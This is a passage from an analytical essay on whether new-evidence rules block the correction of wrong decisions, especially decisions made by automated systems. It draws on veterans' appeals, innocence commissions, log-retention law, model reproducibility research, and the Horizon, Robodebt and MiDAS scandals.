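Some grants also don't correct an error. In 2022 the PACT Act extended benefits to many more veterans exposed to toxic substances. If VA properly refused a claim under the old law and then granted it under the new one, the refusal was not an error. Leaving out such grants would raise the closed-record share. But higher-level reviewers can also grant a claim just because they see the evidence differently, and some of those grants may not correct an error either.

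Appeals to the Board offer a closer comparison because the same judges decide them with and without new evidence. In 2025 they granted at least part of the claim in 34 per cent of appeals on the existing record and in 41 per cent of those where the veteran could add evidence. This gap is much smaller than the one between higher-level reviews and supplemental claims. The people who choose each option differ here too, but judging by these figures, new evidence may explain less of the larger gap than it seems to.

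### Getting past the requirement

The loss also depends on what counts as new. VA's standard is low. According to the National Veterans Legal Services Program, VA accepts a new theory of why the veteran is entitled to the benefit, or a promise to attend a medical examination the veteran missed. It also accepts evidence that was legally part of the earlier record but nobody considered. Once the veteran meets the standard, VA weighs the old evidence along with the new.

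For anyone with a good adviser, *s* in the formula is then close to *rᵥ*, and the rule prevents few corrections. It also filters out few appeals, though it does make people produce paperwork.

Some claimants are still turned down. In two supplemental claims, a veteran named Cash cited a research paper that linked his lung disease to his other conditions. VA turned him down because it said the paper was "not new and relevant", according to a ruling by the Federal Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court.

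The consequences can be severe, as in *Loyd v. Collins* (2025). VA refused a veteran's claim for an eye disability on 22 November 2019. He filed a supplemental claim on 17 November 2020, five days before the year was up, and VA found nothing new and relevant in it. The court for veterans' appeals held that the Board could then consider only whether his evidence was new and relevant, not whether the original refusal was right. If he had asked for a higher-level review on the same day, a senior employee would have examined the original refusal.

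### What rereading catches and misses

VA's files seem to contain plenty of visible errors. VA OIG's *Review of VBA’s Processing of Adverse Actions for Service-Connected Disability Compensation* (2026) estimates that staff made at least one error in about 9,300 (34 per cent) of the 27,100 cases in 2024 in which VA moved to reduce a veteran's compensation. These errors did not necessarily change the amount of compensation. A lawyer at the Board told NOTUS that regional offices were sending up more cases with "very basic errors", and a private lawyer said his office emails VA staff 10 to 15 times a week about something they missed.

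None of this gives a value for *v*. People who read only the file can count visible errors, but not the other decisions that would look wrong if somebody found a missing scan.

Reviewers can correct a high share of visible errors when a skilled person points them out. Under a VA pilot scheme for obvious mistakes that changed the result, an accredited representative must describe the error within 30 days. According to the National Veterans Legal Services Program, VA had found by October 2024 that 65 per cent of requests under the scheme qualified and concerned a wrong decision. But representatives presumably send in their clearest cases, so the figure is weak evidence about veterans without help.

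Criminal courts have a much poorer record. In *Judging Innocence* (2008), Brandon Garrett studied the first 200 people in the United States whom DNA tests cleared after conviction. He found written court decisions from before the DNA result for 133 of them. Courts had reversed only 18 of those convictions, or 14 per cent. The reversal rate for similar rape and murder convictions was statistically no different, which suggests that judges who read the trial record could not tell which prisoners were innocent.

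A reversal did not always help, either. Kirk Bloodsworth won a reversal in Maryland in 1986 because prosecutors had withheld evidence. A second jury convicted him, and he went free only after a DNA test in 1993.

Garrett's 14 per cent probably understates how often rereading the record can correct a wrong result. Someone whom an appeal court frees for good doesn't need a DNA test, so the sample leaves out the clearest successes of closed-record review, such as David Parker's case. Appeal judges also mostly ask whether the trial was lawful, whereas a higher-level reviewer at VA looks for wrong results more directly by asking whether the veteran should get the benefit.

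Still, the study gives reason to doubt that an open rule would correct most visible errors. If *rᵥ* in the earlier example were 14 per cent instead of 30, the new-facts rule would prevent only 8 per cent of corrections, because few visible errors would be corrected even without it.

### Innocence commissions

Scotland and England offer a rough comparison of looser and stricter tests. The Scottish Criminal Cases Review Commission can send a case back to the appeal court if it believes that a miscarriage of justice may have occurred and that a referral is in the interests of justice. The law doesn't require new evidence or a new argument, though since 2010 the commission has had to consider the need for finality. Its counterpart for England and Wales normally needs something new, and must also find a real possibility that the court will overturn the conviction.

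Over their lifetimes, the Scottish commission has referred roughly 5 per cent of its cases and the English one a little under 3 per cent. The new-evidence requirement almost certainly doesn't explain the whole difference, because the English commission must also predict whether an appeal would succeed, and it turns away most of the many applicants who have not yet appealed. If the requirement did explain all of it, it would have prevented over 40 per cent of referrals. About three in ten English referrals fail, so fewer cases are corrected than referred.

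North Carolina has a stricter requirement and a more detailed public count. Its Innocence Inquiry Commission is a state agency that investigates claims by convicted people and can consider only cases with new evidence of innocence. The North Carolina Innocence Inquiry Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) counts 4,296 claims since 2007. Only 20 cases reached a hearing before the commissioners, who sent 17 of them to a panel of three judges. The report counts 16 exonerations in all, including some by another route that ended in a governor's pardon. That is about one for every 270 claims. (The totals do not quite add up, since the separate figures for exonerations come to 17.)

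The new-evidence requirement does not explain the whole drop. The commission rejects more than 60 per cent of cases for four reasons, which it reports as a single figure: the jury had already heard the evidence, the evidence was available when the person pleaded guilty, the complaint was only about procedure, or no reliable evidence pointed to innocence. Only the first two resemble a new-evidence requirement, and many of the people rejected are surely guilty.

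Even so, a very small share of mistakes among the rejected cases would matter. Sixty per cent of the roughly 4,250 closed cases is about 2,550. If one in 200 of those people were innocent and could prove it from the old record, the commission would have turned away about 13 people, nearly as many as it has helped to clear. The one-in-200 rate is invented, and nobody has rechecked the rejected files to find the real rate.

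The requirement is easier to meet in North Carolina than it sounds, because the commission looks for the evidence itself. It can search police stores and court offices. In 80 per cent of its exonerations, officials had said that the evidence was missing or destroyed, and a prisoner acting alone would probably have had to accept that answer. Such an agency raises *rₙ*, so more errors are corrected, but the barrier to correcting visible errors remains.

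One of the commission's cases suggests that a challenge on broader grounds can succeed where one limited to new facts fails. In 2020 the commissioners sent the cases of four men, Christopher Bryant, Jermal Tolliver, Nathan Cauthen and Rayshawn Banner, to a panel of judges, which refused to clear them in 2022. The men then filed an ordinary motion that relied partly on the commission's investigation and partly on procedural issues that the commission does not review. A court granted the motion in September 2025 and dismissed the charges, though an appeal was still pending in January 2026. The commission's future was also in doubt, because the state senate voted in 2025 to abolish it.

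### A range for the loss

In a benefits system like VA's, a new-facts rule would prevent an estimated 10 to 40 per cent of the corrections that an open rule would produce. This range is based on judgement as well as data and is not a statistical margin of error.

The lower estimate is based on a lenient standard for new evidence. Higher-level reviews produced 17 per cent of grants. If two in five of the veterans who received those grants would have won anyway by attaching something new, the loss is about 10 per cent of grants.

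The upper end assumes a strict standard under which a repeated letter or a new theory never qualifies, so the rule also blocks visible errors that now pass as supplemental claims. If a quarter of the supplemental grants are of this kind, which is a guess, the loss is 38 per cent. Adding the returned files would raise it to about 47 per cent, but only if every doubtful assumption pushed the estimate in the same direction. The criminal evidence mainly shows that both of the chances in the formula can be very low, which doesn't narrow the range.

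Some of the veterans' decisions involved software. Government Executive (2025) reports that VA uses automated tools to find data that supports a claim and to summarise the evidence for staff. The published results don't separate these claims from the rest, so we can't tell from them whether automation changes how much correction is lost.

The loss is likely to be higher when one software fault causes many wrong decisions. If the program misreads the word "permanent" in every surgeon's report, all the resulting errors are visible, *n* is zero, and the formula reduces to 1 − *s* ÷ *rᵥ*. With the values from the first example, a new-facts rule would prevent 67 per cent of corrections. If the agency could rerun the files on corrected software and correct nine in ten, the rule would prevent 89 per cent. Claimants who never learn what the program misread would also find it harder to get round the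 rule.

Other features of automation would reduce the percentage of corrections lost. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, warns that VA could find errors harder to detect if it used AI to automate more of its claims work, because such systems lack transparency. And if a summary omits a page, a reviewer who relies on it will miss that page, as the first official did. Both problems lower *rᵥ*, so a new-facts rule would block fewer corrections, but only because visible errors would go uncorrected under any rule.

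## Records to keep and who decides the second time

An error stays visible only while somebody keeps the file. If the agency deletes Palmer's eleven pages, nobody can use them to prove what her surgeon wrote. Even if the agency keeps them, a reviewer may misread them the same way the program did.

### What a later reviewer needs

A reviewer has to work out what the agency knew, what the program did with it and what happened next. In Palmer's case that would take these records:

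| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Each document as it arrived, with the date | The agency had page nine before it decided |
| The source of each item | Whether an earnings figure came from Palmer, her employer or another database |
| The version of the rules or model | Whether a later version fixed a fault that affected her |
| The prompt (the agency's instructions to a language model) and the settings | Whether the instructions pushed the model towards expecting recovery |
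| The output, including any summary or extracted data | The program recorded the injury as temporary |
| What a person did | Whether an official opened the reports or only approved the result |
| The letter | The reason Palmer received, and the date from which her time limits run |

A reviewer who sees "temporary" in the stored output and "permanent" on page nine can find the mistake in minutes without knowing how the program works. Records of the human's part are easier to neglect. The privacy professionals' association IAPP warns in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that organisations tend to point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. It wants them to record who the reviewer was, what they had authority to decide, what should trigger an intervention and where a problem goes next.

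Lawsuits give some idea of how much such records matter. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) examined 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. Among the cases that had ended, challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they had at least some evidence about the system, and in one of the 11 where they had none. The study defined full access as having the input data, the outputs, and either the system's logic or comparable cases.

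The effect of access is almost certainly smaller than the gap suggests, as Stewart acknowledges, because stronger cases are more likely to get that far. The coding may also widen the gap. In borderline cases, Stewart counted challengers as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and people who can do that are likely to win anyway.

### Running a language model again

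A program that applies fixed rules should give the same answer whenever the same version runs on the same inputs, but a language model may not, even with identical settings. Suppliers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of a batch changes with demand. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis that identifies this variation in batch size as the main reason answers vary.

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains how the same input can produce different answers. Changing the batch size, the number of requests processed together, can change the order in which a chip adds numbers, and the chip rounds after each step. If it kept only three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 would come to 100, because it would round 100.4 down twice, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) would come to 101. Real differences are much smaller, but the model uses these numbers to choose each word and builds on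 the words it has already chosen, so a tiny difference can lead to a different answer. Palmer's result could depend on how many other people were using the service that minute.

Engineers can prevent this by fixing the order of the additions, but doing so reduces output. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that adding one request that needed a repeatable answer cut the output of a whole batch by 56 per cent, and suggests that this loss may be why operators mostly reserve the technique for debugging and verification. Zhao and colleagues' method, which handles each prompt separately and then pads every batch to the same size, produced 15 to 324 per cent more output than the existing fixes.

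The existing fixes also fail in some cases. vLLM and SGLang, two common programs for running language models, both offer modes meant to give repeatable results. Qin, Du and colleagues tested four configurations of these modes in *Vosti* (2026). Three of the four gave matching results in every comparison with one small model, but all four produced mismatches in every kind of test with another. The tests compared the raw numbers used to choose each word, so a mismatch does not always mean a different answer. Qin and colleagues' own system, which they verified mathematically, matched in all 5,488 comparisons.

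These guarantees hold only while the hardware and software stay the same. An agency that wanted to reproduce a 2026 answer in 2030 would have to preserve the old software and probably the old type of chip.

It would also need the model, and suppliers retire models quickly. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before a model is retired, after which requests to it fail. Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, became unavailable through Anthropic's own service on 5 August 2026. If Palmer's program relied on that service for the model, it lost access almost seven months before the end of the year in which she can ask for reopening for any reason. OpenAI will shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, although some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown.

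Prompts and settings can disappear too. OpenAI scheduled its service for storing reusable prompts to end on 30 November 2026 and told customers to move their prompts into their own code. Anthropic's October 2026 interface rejects the "temperature" setting, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, so an agency could have a perfect record of an old request and still be unable to resend it.

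Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. That makes a later re-run possible in principle, but it doesn't give an agency or a claimant the right to demand one. An agency that uses a model with openly available weights can keep its own copy.

Palmer can prove the error on page nine with the page and the stored output, without any of this. Re-running the model matters more when no document contradicts the result and the dispute is about the model's judgement. Even an inexact re-run can then be useful. If the same model approves her in 30 of 100 attempts, the refusal depended partly on chance, and she has an argument much like the one from predictive multiplicity.

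### Six months of logs

The EU AI Act, as passed in 2024, requires both providers and users of high-risk systems to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, applies to the companies that provide these systems. The European Commission's *Article 26* covers the organisations that use them. The duty does not expressly cover the decision letter or a note of what an official read.

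It has also been delayed. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment adopted in July, cited late technical standards and a heavier compliance burden than expected as reasons for the delay. The start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those that assess credit, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the same new date.

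Six months is much shorter than the time errors usually take to surface. If Palmer's agency kept its logs for only the six-month minimum, it could delete them on 2 September 2026, three and a half years before she loses the chance to bring new evidence. On the curve fitted earlier to American exonerations, only about 0.4 per cent of eventual discoveries happen within six months. Automated errors may surface sooner, but six years passed between an analyst's report on VA's defective death-benefit letters and the inspector general's review.

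The words "appropriate to the intended purpose" could support a longer period, since six months would be hard to defend for a system whose decisions people can reopen for four years. But an organisation that wants to save on storage or avoid awkward evidence will probably treat the six-month minimum as the norm.

However, the GDPR does not allow an organisation to keep identifiable personal data for longer than its purpose requires. Palmer's medical reports are highly sensitive. They could leak, or a later official could search them for reasons to stop another benefit. Both articles of the AI Act expressly allow data protection law to override the period they set for keeping logs.

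Much of this conflict disappears if the agency treats possible reopening as one of its purposes for keeping the data from the start. The GDPR's right to erasure already exempts data needed for a legal claim. The agency could keep the file for as long as the decision can be reopened, but lock it after the appeal deadline and allow access only for a review or an audit. It could also give Palmer a copy.

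That answer works less well where reopening has no time limit, because the agency might then hold medical records for life. Letting claimants ask for early deletion would help those who value privacy more than the chance of reopening, but a claimant who does not know she was wrongly refused cannot judge what she is giving up. Virginia was able to clear men decades after their convictions because a laboratory worker had happened to keep scraps of evidence.

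### Asking another model

Even with complete records, the agency gains little from asking a second language model to check the refusal if both models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens, using several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one collection of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. In another collection, of 349 models, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random guessing.

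Models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Buying from another supplier therefore does not guarantee independent errors. Two models with no publicly known connection gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong.

Kim and colleagues also simulated job applications, in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none, because the firms tended to reject the same applicants.

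Benefit decisions are closer to true-or-false questions, where two wrong models always give the same answer. What matters there is whether they go wrong on the same cases. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for this. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors (0 if they are unrelated), then:

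share of false claims that both accept = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The table shows how many of a first model's mistakes a second model would repeat if the first accepts 10 per cent of false claims such as "Palmer's injury is temporary". The error rates are invented. Gorbett and colleagues measured average correlations of 0.36 within a family of models and 0.26 across families, using one method of reading the models' internal activity.

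| Second model | Its error rate | Correlation | Mistakes repeated out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors | 10% | 0 | 10 |
| Different family | 10% | 0.26 | 33 |
| Same family | 10% | 0.36 | 42 |
| Same family, more accurate | 5% | 0.36 | 29 |

A more accurate model from the same family would beat an equally accurate one from another family. In actual tests of 15 open-weight models, switching families made little difference. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent by one method and rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent by another. Adding more models may not help much either, since Gorbett and colleagues cite a study in which a panel of nine leading models was worth only about two independent votes.

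An auditor can catch some mistakes shared by two models even without knowing the right answers. The auditor asks both models about two opposite statements separately, such as "the surgeon calls the injury permanent" and "the surgeon calls the injury temporary". If both models accept both statements, both have made a mistake. But if both consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one, the test won't detect the mistake.

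### Asking a person

A person can go back to page nine and read it, but may trust the machine's answer and not look. Research on doctors suggests this risk is real. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which access to an AI system did not necessarily improve doctors' reasoning, and wrong advice could make them less accurate. When primary care clinics in Africa used an AI adviser, 67 of its 115 actively harmful recommendations ended up in the final clinical notes. A more structured way of working with the software can improve diagnosis, according to a randomised trial the paper also cites.

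The staff of those clinics could examine their patients, but an official who reviews Palmer's claim has only documents, and perhaps a summary written by the same software, so the risk may well be greater.

### Rejection without reasons

A reviewer who spots a mistake may send the case back to the software. Chen and colleagues tested how AI systems respond to this, using hospital cases and teaching cases. The systems received the evidence in stages, as a doctor would. At a system's first apparent error, the researchers paused the case and continued it from that point in four ways: with no feedback, with only an instruction to reconsider, with a structured correction that stated the problem, the right action and the reason, or with the same correction in ordinary prose. Clinicians who did not know which feedback the system had received judged the results for 150 errors.

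| Feedback | Original error resolved | New, potentially unsafe problem within two stages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| "Reconsider" | 24.8% | 19.7% |
| Structured correction | 73.6% | 30.2% |

The prose version resolved 72.6 per cent, so what mattered was the content of a correction rather than its format. A bare rejection had almost no effect. If an appeals body returned Palmer's claim for another run without explaining the error, she would probably be refused again.

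Structured corrections also came with more new problems than bare rejections did. The increase was 10.5 percentage points, but its size is uncertain, with a margin of error from 1.9 to 19.1. Just 39.6 per cent of the cases with a structured correction ended with the error resolved, a defensible decision and no new danger. The clinicians judged that only 9 per cent of the corrections themselves introduced a risk. Chen and colleagues suspect that the systems kept following a correction after the patient's condition had changed.

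Benefit claims change more slowly than hospital patients, so this problem may be smaller for Palmer. Still, software corrected to treat her injury as permanent could then get the start date wrong, and a reviewer who checks only the corrected point would miss the new error.

Even the clinicians often disagreed about what counted as an error, and they confirmed only 84 of the 150 original errors. Among those 84, the advantage of a structured correction over a bare rejection was slightly larger, at 54 percentage points.

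In the same study, when the systems received a patient's complete record and had to make the decisions due at earlier stages, 51 per cent of those decisions explicitly relied on results that did not exist at that stage. Software used in a closed-record review could make the same mistake if it saw Palmer's file as it stands today, so the agency has to be able to restore the file as it stood on the day of the decision.

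### Quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

Careful human review does not guarantee better decisions. From 1998, the Board of Veterans' Appeals had experienced staff lawyers check a random 5 per cent of cases before the decisions went out, to find and correct errors. Because the selection was random, researchers could compare these cases with the rest, as in an experiment.

Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, tested the Board's quality checks with three colleagues, including David Ames, who had once run its quality review office. *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system* (Wong, 2019), Stanford's account of the study, describes data on nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016. If the checks had worked, veterans should have appealed checked decisions less often and the court should have sent fewer of them back, but neither rate was measurably different.

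Ho attributes this to conflicting aims. The Board reviewed its own work, and it wanted both high case numbers and a high accuracy rate because these performance measures affected its funding. It counted errors leniently enough to report 91 to 95 per cent accuracy to Congress. Yet when veterans appealed decisions that reviewers had passed, nearly three-quarters of the cases came back. Veterans presumably appealed the weaker decisions, so this is not the error rate for all decisions, but it is hard to reconcile with 95 per cent accuracy. Ames said the programme used some of the Board's most talented lawyers to produce "an essentially arbitrary number".

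The accuracy rate also limits how many decisions the checks could have changed. If reviewers found fault with only 5 to 9 decisions in 100, correcting every one of them would have left at least 91 unchanged.

VA's higher-level reviewers have more room to correct a mistake, because they decide the claim afresh instead of checking a colleague's draft for faults.

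## Reopening every case a faulty system decided

A reviewer who notices the misread word on page nine can correct the decision on Palmer's claim. But if the program misreads that word in every file, thousands of other people need the same correction, and most of them have never asked for one. *Bulk reopening* means reopening every decision a defect affected, without waiting for each person to apply.

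Williams's *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making* lists the "scalability of errors" among the problems that automated decisions create for public law. A program that misreads certain words in a report makes the same mistake whenever those words appear, until somebody changes the code, whereas an official who misreads a report harms one claimant, and a colleague may read the next report correctly.

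### Why nobody sees the pattern

Suppose the fault in Palmer's program wrongly refuses 10,000 people over four years, and 2 per cent of them, or 200 people, complain. If the agency has 50 offices, each receives about one complaint a year. Anyone who compared the 200 files would see that each contained a surgeon's report with the word "permanent" in it. Palmer can't compare them because other people's medical files are confidential, and a reviewer who decides one case at a time has no reason to.

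Evidence of the pattern would help all 200 people, but only the agency or its supplier can assemble it. A new-facts rule therefore requires each claimant to produce evidence that can only be found by comparing cases. The agency may also hide the pattern unintentionally if it corrects decisions only for the few people who fight hardest and leaves the program unchanged.

### Horizon

In 1999 Britain's state-owned Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system built by a Fujitsu subsidiary. The subpostmasters who ran its branches had to replace any cash the accounts showed as missing, and the Post Office prosecuted some of them for theft or false accounting. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* reports that the first prosecutions took place in 2000 and that there were more than 700 convictions by 2015. Cases brought by other prosecutors bring the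 total to more than 900.

Horizon could show a shortfall when no money was missing. At one branch in 2015, a frozen screen led it to record one £8,000 cash transfer four times, so the accounts were £24,000 short. Testers had found accounting faults in 1999, before the national rollout was complete, and Fujitsu kept a log of known errors. Yet many subpostmasters remember the helpline telling them that nobody else had the problem.

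Getting the log took a joint lawsuit by 555 claimants. In December 2019 the High Court ruled that Horizon had contained faults that could cause shortfalls. A subpostmaster on trial in 2005 would have needed the same log to challenge her accounts, and she probably did not know it existed.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare payments with tax records and demanded money back when they appeared not to match. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records gave yearly income, so the program spread that income evenly across the year. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. The program would record her as earning A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she was out of work, and would send her a bill.

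To clear the debt, she had to find payslips that might be years old. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, describes this as a reversal of the burden of proof. The scheme left each person to disprove the debt with new evidence, even though, as Carney adds, the departments' own data contradicted the assumption of steady earnings.

A government lawyer advised in December 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation, but the government issued the first debts in July 2015. In 2017 Terry Carney, who then sat on the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled that an average could not prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme, and because the tribunal did not publish such rulings, other people with the same kind of debt could not learn of them. When Madeleine Masterton brought a test case in 2019, the government cancelled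 her debt, leaving the court nothing to decide.

The next challenger, Deanna Amato, won a court order in November 2019, with the government's agreement, declaring her debt unlawful. In May 2020 the government announced refunds for people whose debts were based on averaging. Carney puts the total at 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people. The government had to repay or write off A$1.751 billion, and the cost reached A$2.4 billion after another settlement in 2025. The average debt was only about A$2,200, which helps explain why so few people challenged theirs in court.

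### MiDAS

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system that looked for benefit fraud. It too spread earnings evenly over weeks in which people might not have worked. When it found a mismatch, it sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used. If no answer came within ten days, it recorded fraud. The person then had 30 days to object.

*Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) reports that the system charged more than 40,000 people and billed them about five times their original benefits, and that 93 per cent of the charges were wrong. The 93 per cent comes from the first 22,427 decisions that Michigan rechecked. A fuller review, finished in August 2017, gave these results:

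| Fraud findings, 2013–2015 | Number | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Made by software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Made with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

That comes to about 44,000 wrong findings. The error rate was much lower when a person took part, although the two groups of cases may have differed. Even then, 44 in 100 fraud findings were wrong, so human involvement was a poor safeguard.

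### Lags of three to twenty years

The table sets out the dates for each system. For MiDAS, the warning is the first federal lawsuit, which came from outside the agency.

| | Horizon | Robodebt | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| First warning | 1999 | December 2014 | April 2015 |
| First wrong decisions | 2000 | July 2015 | October 2013 |
| Official recognition | December 2019 | November 2019 | December 2016 |
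| Collective remedy | May 2024 | May 2020 | August 2017 |
| Scale | Over 900 convictions, not all of them wrong | 794,000 debts | About 44,000 fraud findings |
| First wrong decision to recognition | 19 to 20 years | 4 years 4 months | 3 years 2 months |
| First wrong decision to remedy | About 24 years | 4 years 10 months | 3 years 10 months |
| Warning to recognition | About 20 years | 4 years 11 months | 1 year 8 months |

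The faults in the two benefit systems came to light much faster than the typical wrongful conviction in the American data, where the median lag was 10.7 years. Horizon's took longer. With both Horizon and Robodebt, an insider had seen a problem before the first wrong decision, so better detection alone might not have helped much.

These lags apply to the people at the start of each run. Somebody who received a Robodebt letter in October 2019 waited only weeks. Suppose the debts were spread evenly over the 52 months before the court order. A rule like the one in Palmer's case, which allows reopening for any reason within one year, would have covered 12/52 of them, or 23 per cent. A four-year limit would have covered 92 per cent.

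For MiDAS, a one-year limit would have helped nobody whose case the software alone had decided, because the agency stopped making those decisions in August 2015, sixteen months before it admitted the error rate. For Horizon, even a four-year limit would have excluded almost everyone. These three faults became public scandals, but the lag cannot be measured for a fault that nobody has yet recognised.

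### Convictions quashed by statute

After the 2019 judgment, the courts began to clear subpostmasters one at a time or in small groups. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions it considered. It upheld the other three because it judged that those prosecutions had not depended on Horizon. By January 2024, about three years after the first successful appeals, the courts had overturned fewer than 100 of at least 900 convictions. At that pace, the rest would have taken roughly another 25 years. Some subpostmasters had already died, and others wanted nothing more to do with the courts.

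Parliament then passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024, which quashed most of the remaining convictions on the day it became law in May, without anyone having to apply. Officials can check the Act's conditions from records: the type of offence, the dates, the prosecutor, whether the person worked in a post office, and whether it used Horizon at the time. They don't need evidence about the person's own accounts. Scotland passed its own law a few weeks later.

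Critics objected that Parliament had done the courts' job by declaring hundreds of people innocent in a vote, and that a later government might use the same power to help its friends. The law also cleared some people who had stolen. Kevin Hollinrake, the minister in charge, conceded that it would exonerate an unknown number of them, and the Post Office's chief executive had told ministers that the Post Office would probably have to oppose appeals in 369 cases.

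Ministers replied that the case was exceptional because a public body had brought most of the prosecutions, on evidence it had reason to doubt. After so many years, nobody could reliably sort the guilty from the innocent. Anyone seeking compensation had to sign a statement that they had not committed the offence, and could be charged with fraud if it was false. This answers the worry about guilty people fairly well, but the constitutional worry is harder to answer because the answer depends on Parliament not doing this again.

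Before Horizon, some Post Office branches used a program called Capture. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records Lord Beamish's argument that Horizon had set a clear precedent for the Capture convictions, of which he thought there were fewer than 30. The government wanted the Criminal Cases Review Commission to consider them one by one, and the Post Office was opposing the first appeal, which concerned a woman who had already died. Flinders's *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (2026) reports that in June an influential group told the Post Office there was a "clear case" that the convictions were unsafe.

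The 2024 Act also excluded convictions that the Court of Appeal had already upheld, so a few people who had appealed early ended up worse off than those who had done nothing. It left out about 100 subpostmasters whom the Department for Work and Pensions had prosecuted over benefit fraud. Flinders (2026) reported in *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* that the department's own reviews of those cases were still moving slowly in July 2026.

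### The presumption that computers work

Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the machine had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. The Law Commission recommended dropping this rule in 1997, according to the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). The Post Office had argued for the change, according to Solicitors Journal. Courts now presume that a computer was working correctly. If a defendant shows that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution has to prove that it was reliable.

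It is hard to say how many convictions the presumption caused. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* reports that its writer knows of no subpostmaster's case in which anyone quoted the presumption. But under the presumption, defendants need the supplier's error log to raise a doubt about the system, and they may not get the log until they have raised one. In the March 2026 debate, Baroness Kidron asked how a person could prove a glitch without proper access to the system.

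The amendment before the House of Lords that day would have abolished the presumption. Under the text in Parallel Parliament, a court could still have admitted computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge, but it would have had to be reasonably satisfied that any other computer evidence was reliable. One supporter pointed to stricter rules in France, Germany and India, where criminal trials continue. The sponsor withdrew the amendment after the minister indicated that she would address the matter through court rules.

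Those rules seem likely to do less. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* warn of "potentially severe consequences" if prosecutors had to prove in every case that a computer worked, although the withdrawn amendment would not have required that. The committee approved a draft for ministers to discuss with the peers involved. Its agenda describes the aim as encouraging compliance with existing conditions on hearsay evidence, which would leave the presumption in place. The next set of amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, was made in June and does not change the hearsay rules.

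In May 2026, the US federal courts' Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) also did not recommend action for now on a proposed rule for machine-generated evidence.

### Drug laboratories and police officers

Criminal courts have more experience with widespread errors caused by people than with those caused by machines. Keever (2023), in *Mass Exonerations*, counts 39 group exonerations in the United States, covering nearly 35,000 defendants. Most, if not all, of these group exonerations began with a discovery in a single case. More than 32,000 of the convictions came from two scandals at drug laboratories in Massachusetts, involving the chemists Annie Dookhan and Sonja Farak. One group in Michigan involved a faulty device for testing drivers' blood alcohol.

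In January 2017 the highest court in Massachusetts refused to throw out all of Dookhan's cases at once. Instead, it gave prosecutors 90 days to list the convictions they wanted to keep and could prove without her work. In April they dropped more than 21,000 and kept a few hundred. Defendants did not have to do anything to have their convictions dropped.

Texas courts took a different approach to Jonathan Salvador, an analyst at a state laboratory in Houston who had worked on nearly 5,000 cases. A prisoner had to show that Salvador, as a state employee, had committed several acts of deliberate misconduct in other cases, had handled the prisoner's own sample at about the same time, and could have done the same to it. The court would then infer that the evidence was false unless prosecutors rebutted the inference, but the prisoner still had to show that the false evidence mattered to the conviction.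 The courts later applied the same reasoning to Gerald Goines, a Houston drugs officer who had lied to obtain a search warrant.

The inference applies even better to software than to people. Salvador may have tested many samples honestly, but a program with fixed rules processes the same input the same way every time. Palmer would need to show only that the agency used the faulty version and that her file contained the word that triggers the fault.

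When courts hear complaints separately, wrongful convictions can stand for years, as they did in Chicago. At his trial in 2006, Ben Baker told the judge that Sergeant Ronald Watts had framed him for refusing to pay a bribe, but the judge believed the police. Federal agents arrested Watts in 2012, yet Baker's conviction stood until 2016. In November 2017 a judge cleared 15 more men in one day, and courts have now thrown out more than 200 convictions tied to Watts.

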